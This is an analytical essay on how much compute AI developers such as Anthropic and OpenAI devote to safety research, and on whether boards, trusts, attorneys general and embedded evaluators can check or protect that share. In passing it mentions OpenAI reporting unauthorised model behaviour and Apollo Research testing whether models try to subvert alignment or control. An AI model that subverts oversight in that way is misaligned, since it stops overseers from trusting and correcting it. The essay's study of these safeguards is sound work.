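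By the same accounts, doubling safety's share of research compute from 6 to 12 percent would have cost about $360 million more over the half-year. Taking that compute from the rest of research and internal use would have cut those uses by a little over 6 percent. Taking it from paying customers would have cut the compute that served them by 15 percent, and at Anthropic's average revenue per dollar of serving cost, the company would have given up about $2.4 billion in sales. Cutting capability research looks much cheaper, but Anthropic seems to value that research very highly. It tells investors that it is "first and foremost a research lab". From this and the company's shortage of compute, Gan infers that it turns away sales to keep chips in research, which would mean that it values a unit of research compute above the revenue that unit could earn. Anthropic's executives would therefore have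 strong reasons to refuse a request to move compute from capability research to safety.

### Counting papers instead

Since companies publish so little about compute, some outsiders have counted research papers instead. In January 2026, Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. The OpenAI posts went back to 2016, the Anthropic posts to 2021 and the DeepMind index to 2023. Finke gave each title to one of Google's Gemini models and asked for the probabilities that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else. A post or paper counted as safety if its safety probability was above one half. Finke then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

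Anthropic's share fell markedly over the period, while OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its output around 2023, and that someone looking only at recent output might rank OpenAI as its equal. The companies' margins of error overlapped or nearly did, and Finke warned that it was doubtful how well the count reflected what it was meant to measure.

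Readers who commented on Finke's post found more serious problems. Anthropic puts many safety posts on a separate alignment blog, which the count had missed, so part of the fall may reflect where Anthropic publishes. DeepMind also freely publishes much scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its research. The most damaging objection was that companies rarely publish the research that makes their leading models more capable, so a count of publications can greatly exaggerate safety's share. Finke accepted the point about the alignment blog and said a second version seemed necessary.

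Leaving out the alignment blog lowers the apparent share of Anthropic's research devoted to safety, and leaving out secret capability work raises it. These errors do not cancel out, and the size of each probably changes from year to year, so even the downward trend could be an artefact. As Finke acknowledged, Anthropic might have devoted a steady share of its research to safety while its product teams started writing more blog posts.

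Papers would be a poor measure of compute even if companies published everything. A training run that occupies tens of thousands of chips for months may lead to one technical report, and so may a study of a small model on a few chips. Finke counts each as one unit. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) attributes 969 papers on generative AI to Google DeepMind, after adjusting for authorship, against 64 to OpenAI and 62 to Anthropic. Google DeepMind's count is about 15 times OpenAI's, but this doesn't mean it had 15 times the compute. The same study cites a suggestion that DeepMind may be holding back research for competitive reasons, so its published output could fall while its work grew.

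Publications are more useful for learning which kinds of safety research a company does. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorts papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind into 11 categories. This can reveal that a company has published nothing on some problem, which a single percentage would hide. The study excludes unpublished research and anything a company shared in a form other than a paper, so a company may still have people working in a category where it has no papers.

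### What other developers disclose

No other leading developer appears to have published a comparable share for safety, though OpenAI has released other information. The day before Anthropic's post, OpenAI said it would regularly report unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and it disclosed six such reports. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published later in 2026, reports how well the company's models predict text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text on average, so lower is better. On OpenAI's logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the company's recent models score below 0.8.

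OpenAI hopes that developers will compare such scores and use them in setting shared safety standards. Publishing the scores shows competitors roughly where the company stands, but perplexity measures progress in capability. A regulator could learn from it that OpenAI's models had improved quickly, but not whether safety researchers had a tenth of the chips or a hundredth.

Outsiders can estimate the broad division of compute without much help from developers. The research group Epoch AI estimated that research and development made up about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. The S-1 later implied that at least 62 percent had gone to uses other than serving paying customers, a similar figure, though it also includes free users and internal work. Safety's share is harder to estimate from outside because it is a small part of the research total and safety researchers use the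 same chips as everyone else, so it can't be seen in contracts or customer revenue.

*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, similarly finds that outside knowledge of how AI companies use AI in their own research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. A company that publishes a figure voluntarily can stop when the figure becomes embarrassing, and an outsider who notices can do little except point it out. Gan notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies made in September 2026, sets no amount of compute for safety research. It commits the companies to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to have independent auditors assess their controls, but they could do both without revealing how much compute they devote to safety.

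### The promise that Anthropic rewrote

A developer can change its safety commitments even if it keeps perfect records. Anthropic's public Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more dangerous. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies instead on risk reports and published plans for safety work.

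The argument for the change is that if one company stops and its rivals continue, the rivals will reach the dangerous capabilities first, possibly with weaker safeguards, and the company that stopped will have less influence over what happens next. Anthropic's later position follows the same logic. In thezvi's reading of the S-1, the company will admit outside evaluators on its own initiative but will slow frontier model development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

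Critics saw the revision as a serious loss, and the newsletter Transformer headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses*. Their best argument is that the new condition releases Anthropic from pausing when a rival is close behind, which is when the temptation to skip a safeguard is strongest. A company far ahead of its rivals loses little by pausing and might do so without a pledge. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is.

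Anthropic may well be right that a lone pause would achieve little. If so, the original pledge was a mistake, and withdrawing it was better than keeping a promise the company no longer meant to honour. But any employee who joined because of the pledge, or any official who thought it made regulation less urgent, had relied on something Anthropic could cancel by publishing a new version. Anthropic did at least change its policy openly, in a dated, numbered version that anyone can compare with the old one. Kwon, by contrast, widened OpenAI's compute pledge in a letter, presenting the wider meaning as the original one.

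Anthropic has still slowed some of its work since then. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Anthropic also tells investors that it has postponed releases and limited the initial availability of models so that safety measures could keep up. Such delays can be a bigger sacrifice than giving safety a few more percentage points of compute, but they aren't counted in safety's share of compute. Anthropic also chose these delays itself, and could have gone ahead without breaking the revised policy's terms on pausing.

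A reserve of compute could disappear in the same way. Suppose a developer promised 10 percent of its research compute to safety in January, and a rival released a stronger model in June. In July the developer could revise its policy to keep the reserve only while it held a clear lead. The safety team would then lose its chips, even though the developer's records and labels were accurate. To prevent this, the original promise would have to limit how it could be changed, for example by requiring a year's notice or the consent of a body whose members the executives cannot replace. Anthropic already has a trust that shares control of the company, but how useful it would be to require the trust's consent would depend on whether the trust could refuse.

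## Boards, trusts and foundations that share control

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors and gives advice, but under the powers the company has published, it could not have vetoed the rewriting of the Responsible Scaling Policy. At OpenAI, a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the company that sells ChatGPT. Both companies cite these bodies as evidence that profit will not override their missions. But to protect a safety team's compute, someone outside management needs the specific power to see how much the team gets, approve the amount or block a cut.

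### What the OpenAI Foundation controls

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. It later ran its commercial business through a subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In late 2024 investors put in $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, pressed it to change the plan. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit still controls.

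The Foundation owns 26 percent of that company and Microsoft owns 27 percent. The Foundation's control comes from a special class of stock and does not depend on the size of its stake. OpenAI set out the terms in a memorandum of understanding with the California Department of Justice (2025). While the Foundation holds the special stock, its board alone appoints the company's directors, and the board can also remove them. The board also decides whether the Foundation gives up the stock.

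The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its governance guidelines or its stated mission, sell itself or its material assets, issue more of the special stock, create most other kinds of share that vote for directors, or amend its charter in ways that single out the Foundation for harm. This list does not include budgets or compute, so the company could cut safety research from 10 percent of its compute to 1 percent without asking the Foundation.

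Another clause in the memorandum comes closer to giving the Foundation a claim on the company's chips, and using it would be more direct than replacing directors. The company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably requires for its mission, including access to research, models and employees. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The clause does not mention compute, but its list of resources is open-ended. The board could, for example, ask for 5 percent of the company's chips to run safety research under its own direction, and declare the request reasonable. Executives would surely object that the clause exists to support a charity's work, not to create a second research laboratory, and they might win. There is no sign that the Foundation has tried this.

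The Foundation's board would largely be making such a request to itself. The terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) require only two of the Foundation's directors to stay off the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange this. The others may sit on both boards. OpenAI promised California that these shared directors would take annual training on their duty to the mission. The company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

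The Foundation can also make grants. When OpenAI restructured, it announced that the Foundation would commit $25 billion to health research and to "AI resilience", meaning protection against the risks of AI, but did not say how much would go to each. The undertakings to the attorneys general set no minimum for spending on AI safety and no date for paying anything. Grants to outside researchers, even generous ones, would not give OpenAI's own safety team more of OpenAI's chips.

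### A committee that can stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, holds the strongest safety power at OpenAI. It reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can order extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The company also agreed to a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise letters against the restructuring, saw the committee's authority as one of two "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

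It is unclear whether the approval right covers compute. The committee oversees safety "processes and practices" in developing and deploying models. Cutting the safety team's chips might count as changing a practice, but the wording better fits tests and safeguards for a particular model. The committee could protect a reserve more reliably by refusing to let OpenAI release its next model until the safety team has received what it was owed. A delayed launch would probably cost OpenAI far more than the missing chips, so the threat would be credible if the committee were willing to make it.

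The committee would first have to learn of the shortfall. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information the directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security. If executives never tell the directors how much compute safety research uses, Kolter won't learn it through them. The memorandum gives the committee no right to inspect records of chip use and no staff of its own. Executives reportedly settled the Superalignment team's requests for compute themselves, so the requests might not have appeared in board minutes.

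Hedley sees another silver lining in the duty of the company's directors to consider only the mission in matters of safety and security. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, expects little from OpenAI's boards on safety. According to Gioino, Ebrahim noticed that the mission statement in OpenAI's latest tax filing no longer contains the word "safely", and concluded that it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. But the tax filing may be less important than the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. The memorandum refers to the mission in the certificate, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes that mission as including "safe development and distribution".

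The discretion that the duty leaves to directors is a larger gap than the missing word. A director thinking only of humanity could sincerely believe that a stronger medical model would do more good than another thousand chips for alignment research. It would be hard to prove in court that this director had broken the duty.

California's attorney general gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a weakening of its right to appoint directors. OpenAI must also give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. It does not have to give notice before cutting safety compute. However, its senior people must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and OpenAI has promised to provide timely information about its operations before those meetings. An official could put safety's share of compute on the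 agenda every time, at almost no cost and without a new law.

These arrangements may not last. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's consent, but an attorney general could agree to soften it. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it harder to sell shares at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked for changes.

### What Anthropic's Trust can do

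Anthropic created its Trust in 2023 as a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim and has no named beneficiaries. It has up to five trustees, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first five. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Neil Buddy Shah, a global health executive, chairs the Trust. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined in 2026. The Trust holds one share of a special class, Class T, which elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), a report on the company's first day of trading on 19 November.

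The four directors, who form a bare majority of the board, could approve a budget that guaranteed safety research a minimum share of compute. The Trust has no such power. When Anthropic introduced the Trust, it said it did not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. The company must notify the Trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business, but moving chips from a safety experiment to a product launch is unlikely to be one of them. The trustees also cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust acts only through its seats on the board.

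Suppose Anthropic had promised a compute reserve and its executives quietly halved it. The trustees would first have to learn of the cut, perhaps from an employee. They could then ask their four directors to reverse it. If those directors refused, the Trust could replace them, and the new majority could order Amodei to restore the reserve, or dismiss him. That might take months, and by then other teams would have used the computing time. But the trustees might not need to replace anyone, because directors who owe their seats to the Trust have good reason to listen to it.

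The trustees would also need to know what to ask. After reading Anthropic's S-1, thezvi concludes that the Trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Bernanke's appointment fits that description because Anthropic presented him as an authority on how economies respond to disruption, but the first five trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded an organisation for alignment research. An economist can easily ask why safety's share fell from 6 percent to 3, but would need help to tell whether the work counted in the 6 percent was safety research.

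Anthropic's directors also have more legal freedom than OpenAI's to put the business first. They have the ordinary balancing duty of a public benefit corporation and no separate rule for safety, so a director could openly argue that customers need the chips more this quarter. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names the members of the board's safety and risk committee as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both are better placed than the trustees to demand a regular figure for safety compute, because they sit on the board that oversees the executives.

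### Who can overrule the Trust

Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold one Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose. Mint reports that any four founders can decide how to vote the share, and that each founder keeps a say until selling or giving away 98 percent of the stock he or she held at the listing. Investors who bought shares on the stock exchange get one vote per share but cannot outvote the founders.

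The founders cannot remove the Trust's directors with that share alone, but according to thezvi, the founders and their employees together can overrule the Trust. The employees receive shares that vote only on certain special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Investors had a similar power under the original design. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority grew as the Trust gained seats.

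A decent argument for an override is that trustees choose their own successors, so without one nobody could easily remove a group that behaved foolishly. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the Trust, describes it as "a kind of modest experiment", and experiments sometimes need to be stopped. But an override limits what the Trust can protect. If Anthropic promised never to cut a safety reserve without the trustees' consent, the founders and staff could in principle remove the trustees' power to refuse.

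The founders have a lot of money at stake in such a decision. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each has between 241 million and 246 million shares, including some options and similar rights, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, but the pledges aren't binding, and a founder who means to honor the pledge may still want the shares to be worth as much as possible.

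The founders' control will end when most of them have gone. The Class F share will then lapse, and the board will move to staggered three-year terms. thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on, but thinks this will probably happen only after the most dramatic AI advances that Anthropic anticipates. If that is right, the Trust will be strongest only after the most important decisions about safety compute have been made.

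The table shows what each body can do about a safety team's compute. "None stated" means that no such right appears in the published terms.

| Body | Right to see how much compute safety gets | Right to approve or block a cut | Power over directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's board | None stated | None stated, though it can demand resources for its own work | Appoints and removes all the company's directors |
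| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Its chair sees what the company's directors see | Unclear, but it can halt a release | None of its own |
| California's attorney general | Can ask at quarterly meetings | None, except through a court if OpenAI breaks its undertakings | None |
| Anthropic's Trust | None stated, beyond notice of certain major actions | None stated | Elects and removes four of seven |
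| Anthropic's founders | Those who run the company can get any figure | Those who run the company decide | Control the election of the other three |

### A fund that Anthropic owns

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. According to Sultan and Shah in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, the fund might give money to nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly or help workers whose jobs AI affects. The fund is not a safety budget. Anthropic says its safety research stays in the business because it has commercial value as well as public benefits, as Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reports. But the fund is a very large example of a developer owning the assets it has set aside.

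Anthropic issued 846,840,960 shares for the fund, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. That is almost a hundred times what a year of safety compute would have cost Anthropic at its estimated spending rate for early 2026. The shares belong to a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. A sole owner normally chooses the company's managers and can rewrite its rules. When Anthropic announced the fund, it had not published detailed governance rules or a payment timetable, but it promised more information in the following months.

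Unless those rules restrict it, Anthropic could leave the shares untouched for ten years, change the fund's purposes, or have the fund sell its shares and return the proceeds to the parent company. Nothing suggests that it plans to do any of this. If it did, the obvious people to object would be the fund's managers, who would work for Anthropic. No charity or group of workers could easily sue, because Anthropic has not yet promised any of them a payment.

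The fund's growth is also up to Anthropic. The board may add up to 2 percent of the company's shares each time the share price rises by half, but it has not promised to add any. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, counting all the shares it may have to issue. If that value rose by half, an extra 2 percent would be worth $45 billion.

One reason for this design, according to Anthropic, is that a company of this kind can make a wider range of gifts than a conventional charity, including direct payments to people. The fund's shares carry no votes, so the executives cannot use them to increase their control, and Anthropic has ruled out spending the fund's equity on lobbying or political contributions. Anthropic would also be embarrassed if it took back money it had publicly described as a benefit to the world.

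A safety reserve would need stronger protection than the risk of embarrassment. If Anthropic put $1 billion for safety research into a subsidiary like this one, the money would appear under a separate name, but the same executives could still redirect it in a bad year. The OpenAI Foundation's assets are better protected because they belong to a charity, and an attorney general can sue if its directors misuse them. Anthropic could protect its fund similarly by transferring the shares to an independent charity, but it would then be unable to take them back and would lose much of the flexibility it wanted.

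### Are they nominal overseers?

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, an American consumer group, called the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "illusory" when the restructuring went through. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes him as saying there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's Trust. Both the nonprofit and the Trust depend on executives to tell them how compute is used, and neither has a stated right to the underlying records.

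Members of these bodies are also easier to replace than they look. An Anthropic trustee who makes trouble needs the other trustees' votes within a year to stay on, and shareholders may change what the trustees can do. The OpenAI Foundation also has a financial reason not to delay a launch. If a delay took $100 billion off OpenAI's value, the Foundation would lose $26 billion. Its directors could in good faith let the launch go ahead because they wanted the money for medical research. Anthropic's trustees have no such stake, which is an advantage of the Trust's design.

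Defenders of these bodies can answer that the power to appoint directors works mostly as a deterrent. A chief executive who knows that the Foundation can replace the whole board will avoid provoking it, so the Foundation may have influence even if the two never quarrel in public. Directors also have legal duties that courts can enforce, and the attorneys general have already kept the nonprofit in control of OpenAI's business.

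The attorneys general succeeded partly because OpenAI could not comfortably complete a transaction of that size while two states might go to court to stop it. Moving chips away from a safety team requires no outside approval, so an attorney general who wanted to prevent it would first have to discover it and then start a dispute. The argument that executives will restrain themselves because they anticipate a reaction has the same weakness, since they have little reason to fear a reaction to something that nobody will notice.

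### The test in November 2023

OpenAI's board used its greatest power in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had lost its confidence. On paper, the board was stronger than any of the bodies at Anthropic today, because its directors could remove the chief executive directly and had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. The dismissal threatened OpenAI's valuation of more than $80 billion, and with it the value of employees' shares. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Microsoft, venture capitalists and the staff pressed for Altman's return. He was back as chief executive in five days, and two of the directors who had voted against him resigned.

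This is strong evidence for the critics. The board had the power of appointment and the legal freedom that defenders of such bodies rely on, yet its decision was reversed within a week. No attorney general intervened to save it. Delaware's attorney general opened her review almost a year later, in response to a planned restructuring through which OpenAI tried to abolish the board's power. That restructuring resulted from the dismissal, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

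But Weissman's complaint doesn't quite fit the episode. The nonprofit's directors did try to impose their judgement on the business by dismissing Altman, the most drastic step available to them. They failed because the company could not function without its staff and investors, who preferred Altman to the board. A clearer legal right to dismiss him would not have changed that.

During that week Anthropic's investors and customers asked Brian Israel, its general counsel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it could not. The present structure mostly supports him, since the trustees would have to act through directors before anyone could dismiss Amodei. That requirement reassures investors about a sudden dismissal, but it also makes it harder for the trustees to intervene. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave before they got their way, whereas any trustee considering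 a confrontation at Anthropic would know that its employees and founders have votes that could overrule the trustees.

The episode also shows that the power to dismiss a chief executive is poorly suited to a dispute over chips. If Altman had ignored an order from the board to honour the 20 percent pledge, the board could only have threatened to dismiss him, which would have risked a crisis that endangered every employee's shares. Few directors would do that over a late delivery of chips. A right to refuse any transfer out of the reserve would have been much easier to use, since it is hard to imagine OpenAI's staff resigning over a few thousand processors. No overseer at either company clearly has that right, and one that did would still need somebody to report that the chips had moved.

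## Outside evaluators inside the companies

A board can ask executives whether a safety team received its chips, or it can send someone independent to check. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside researchers, known in the industry as embedded evaluators, work in their offices with access to models and records that outsiders rarely see. These evaluators mostly study how AI models behave. As the companies and evaluators have described them, none of the agreements includes checking how much compute goes to safety, though at least one gives evaluators enough access to do so.

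### What an audit of a promise involves

An audit begins with a claim, such as "safety research received 10 percent of our research compute last quarter". The auditor checks the claim against a standard that defines what counts as safety research and how to count compute. The auditor then decides which evidence to examine and signs an opinion that other people can rely on without seeing the evidence.

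Most outside evaluators at AI companies have assessed models rather than the money and compute reserved for safety. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about capabilities and safeguards. An evaluator could run such tests without learning how many chips the safety team had.

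An audit is of little use if the company picks the evidence. Suppose a developer that promised 10 percent of its compute to safety gives an accountant a spreadsheet of safety jobs, and the accountant confirms that they make up 10 percent of the total listed. If that total leaves out a data centre full of new chips, the accountant has checked the arithmetic but not whether the developer kept its promise.

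*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for audits of AI developers. It proposes that outsiders with "deep, secure access to non-public information" verify developers' claims about safety and security, and judge their practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover whole companies, not only models, because risk also comes from hardware and from how a company makes decisions. Auditors' access would include compute allocation, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff.

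A compute pledge fits this plan as a claim about governance, but it fits less well with the four kinds of risk around which Brundage and colleagues organise their audits: misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, poor information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. An auditor could cover all four without asking whether the safety team had enough chips. Nearly 50 people contributed to the plan, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three organisations that have since agreed to assess OpenAI. These staff know the practical obstacles well, but their employers would gain if audits became routine.

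### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can sign the same statement after very different amounts of checking, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They define the levels for audits in general, and the examples below illustrate how the levels could apply to a compute pledge.

- Level 1 matches the best practice among AI evaluators at the start of 2026. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly vouch for the properties of a particular system. For a compute pledge, this might mean reading the company's summary of chip use and questioning the people who prepared it.
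- Level 2 gives the auditor more non-public information, less need to trust the company's statements, and a view of risks across the company. The auditor might read the original logs of which jobs ran on which chips, and interview the researchers who asked for them.
- Level 3 leaves fewer assumptions untested and takes in more of the company's systems and processes. The auditor might look for evidence from outside the logs that they are complete.
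- Level 4 lets the auditor rule out any deception by the company that would change the conclusion. The auditor would have to exclude forged logs and undeclared data centres.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They say levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

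Level 2 would probably be enough to catch most diversions of a safety reserve. Former members of OpenAI's Superalignment team say executives turned down the team's requests, and an auditor with accurate logs and a few candid interviews could have established that in weeks. Nobody has accused OpenAI of forging records to hide what the team received. Forgery would become a bigger worry if companies faced heavy fines for missing their targets.

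An audit opinion also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. An opinion on one quarter's compute would be weak evidence about the next quarter if the company had started a huge training run in between.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The Accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding.

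ITPro reports that OpenAI cited the Accord when it announced its evaluators in November, so the Accord seems to have had some effect. But OpenAI also said that the industry has no agreed standard for such assessments. One signatory could therefore open its records to an auditor for a year while another allowed two weeks of tests on a single model, and both could say they had an independent assessment.

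### The agreements

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the first to promise embedded evaluators, on 12 September, and Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same. In October Anthropic gave company laptops, desks and access to internal systems to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The table lists the main terms of all seven agreements as the parties or the press have described them. "Not given" means those descriptions do not specify the term.

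| Company and evaluator | Subject | Staff or length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | One review | Narrow | SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval |
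| Anthropic and Accenture | Tests of models, their alignment and their safeguards | Five-year investment plan | Employee-like access is the aim, but more limited than METR's at first | More limited than METR's at first |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert alignment or control | Six staff for four months | Agreed models, periods and questions, and employees OpenAI has approved | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence |
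| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not given | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Not given |
| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions |
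| OpenAI and Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Not given | "Deep access" to models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the most generous. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the six METR evaluators as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks. METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic cannot see the information these six receive.

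Anthropic did not offer all this at first. Reuters reported in the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had published its own proposals, which included private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about redactions.

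Anthropic plans three tiers of access for outside evaluators. METR is the only one in the top tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, is in the bottom tier, where evaluators do narrow studies and need permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access once the current review is finished. An evaluator that hopes for more access may be tempted to write a more favorable report, so it would be better to settle the terms before the work starts.

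OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models pursue hidden aims, will test four claims, including that training did not reward subversion and that models have not attempted it during internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the deal. OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold information merely because it was unfavourable.

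Under the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms of the seven. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, can ask for more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides each request. Transluce will then publish its requests, OpenAI's decisions, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives or to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the Committee will receive the complete, unredacted report.

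The Committee will thus get findings from someone the executives do not employ. It otherwise depends on executives and the company's directors for information. The findings will concern alignment tests, but a report on compute could go to the Committee the same way.

### Nobody is checking the split of compute

The published descriptions of these agreements do not mention the safety budget or the division of compute at either OpenAI or Anthropic. thezvi complains more broadly that none of OpenAI's four agreements tests whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. The 20 percent pledge is one of those commitments. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a study of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect decisions to release models, but not on how OpenAI allocates chips.

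METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to covering money and compute reserved for safety. METR can report on the company's practices, and Anthropic expects evaluators to monitor figures like its 6 percent for safety. In a related review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR assessed the major claims about risks from automated research, including whether Anthropic had given enough information to support them. METR relied partly on non-public internal evidence and tried to mark where that evidence affected its conclusions. A review of safety compute could take the same form.

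METR could probably publish safety's share of compute if it measured it, though nothing in the reported terms obliges it to. Secrecy might be an obstacle, because according to Clubic, Anthropic regards details about training and computing power as commercial secrets. But the categories for redaction that the press has reported are customer data, legal advice and model architecture, and a percentage is none of these. Anthropic has also already published such a percentage itself.

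Anthropic says that embedded evaluators can "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments", as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. But Anthropic has not committed to reserving any share of its compute for safety, so METR could measure the share but would have no commitment to compare it with. OpenAI has made such a commitment but has not asked any of its four assessors to check it.

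### Money and independence

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to observe cooling-off periods when people move between a developer and an auditor. They also want standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that reduce their dependence on the companies they audit. One option is a fund that several developers pay into. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, so OpenAI accepts at least some of these proposals.

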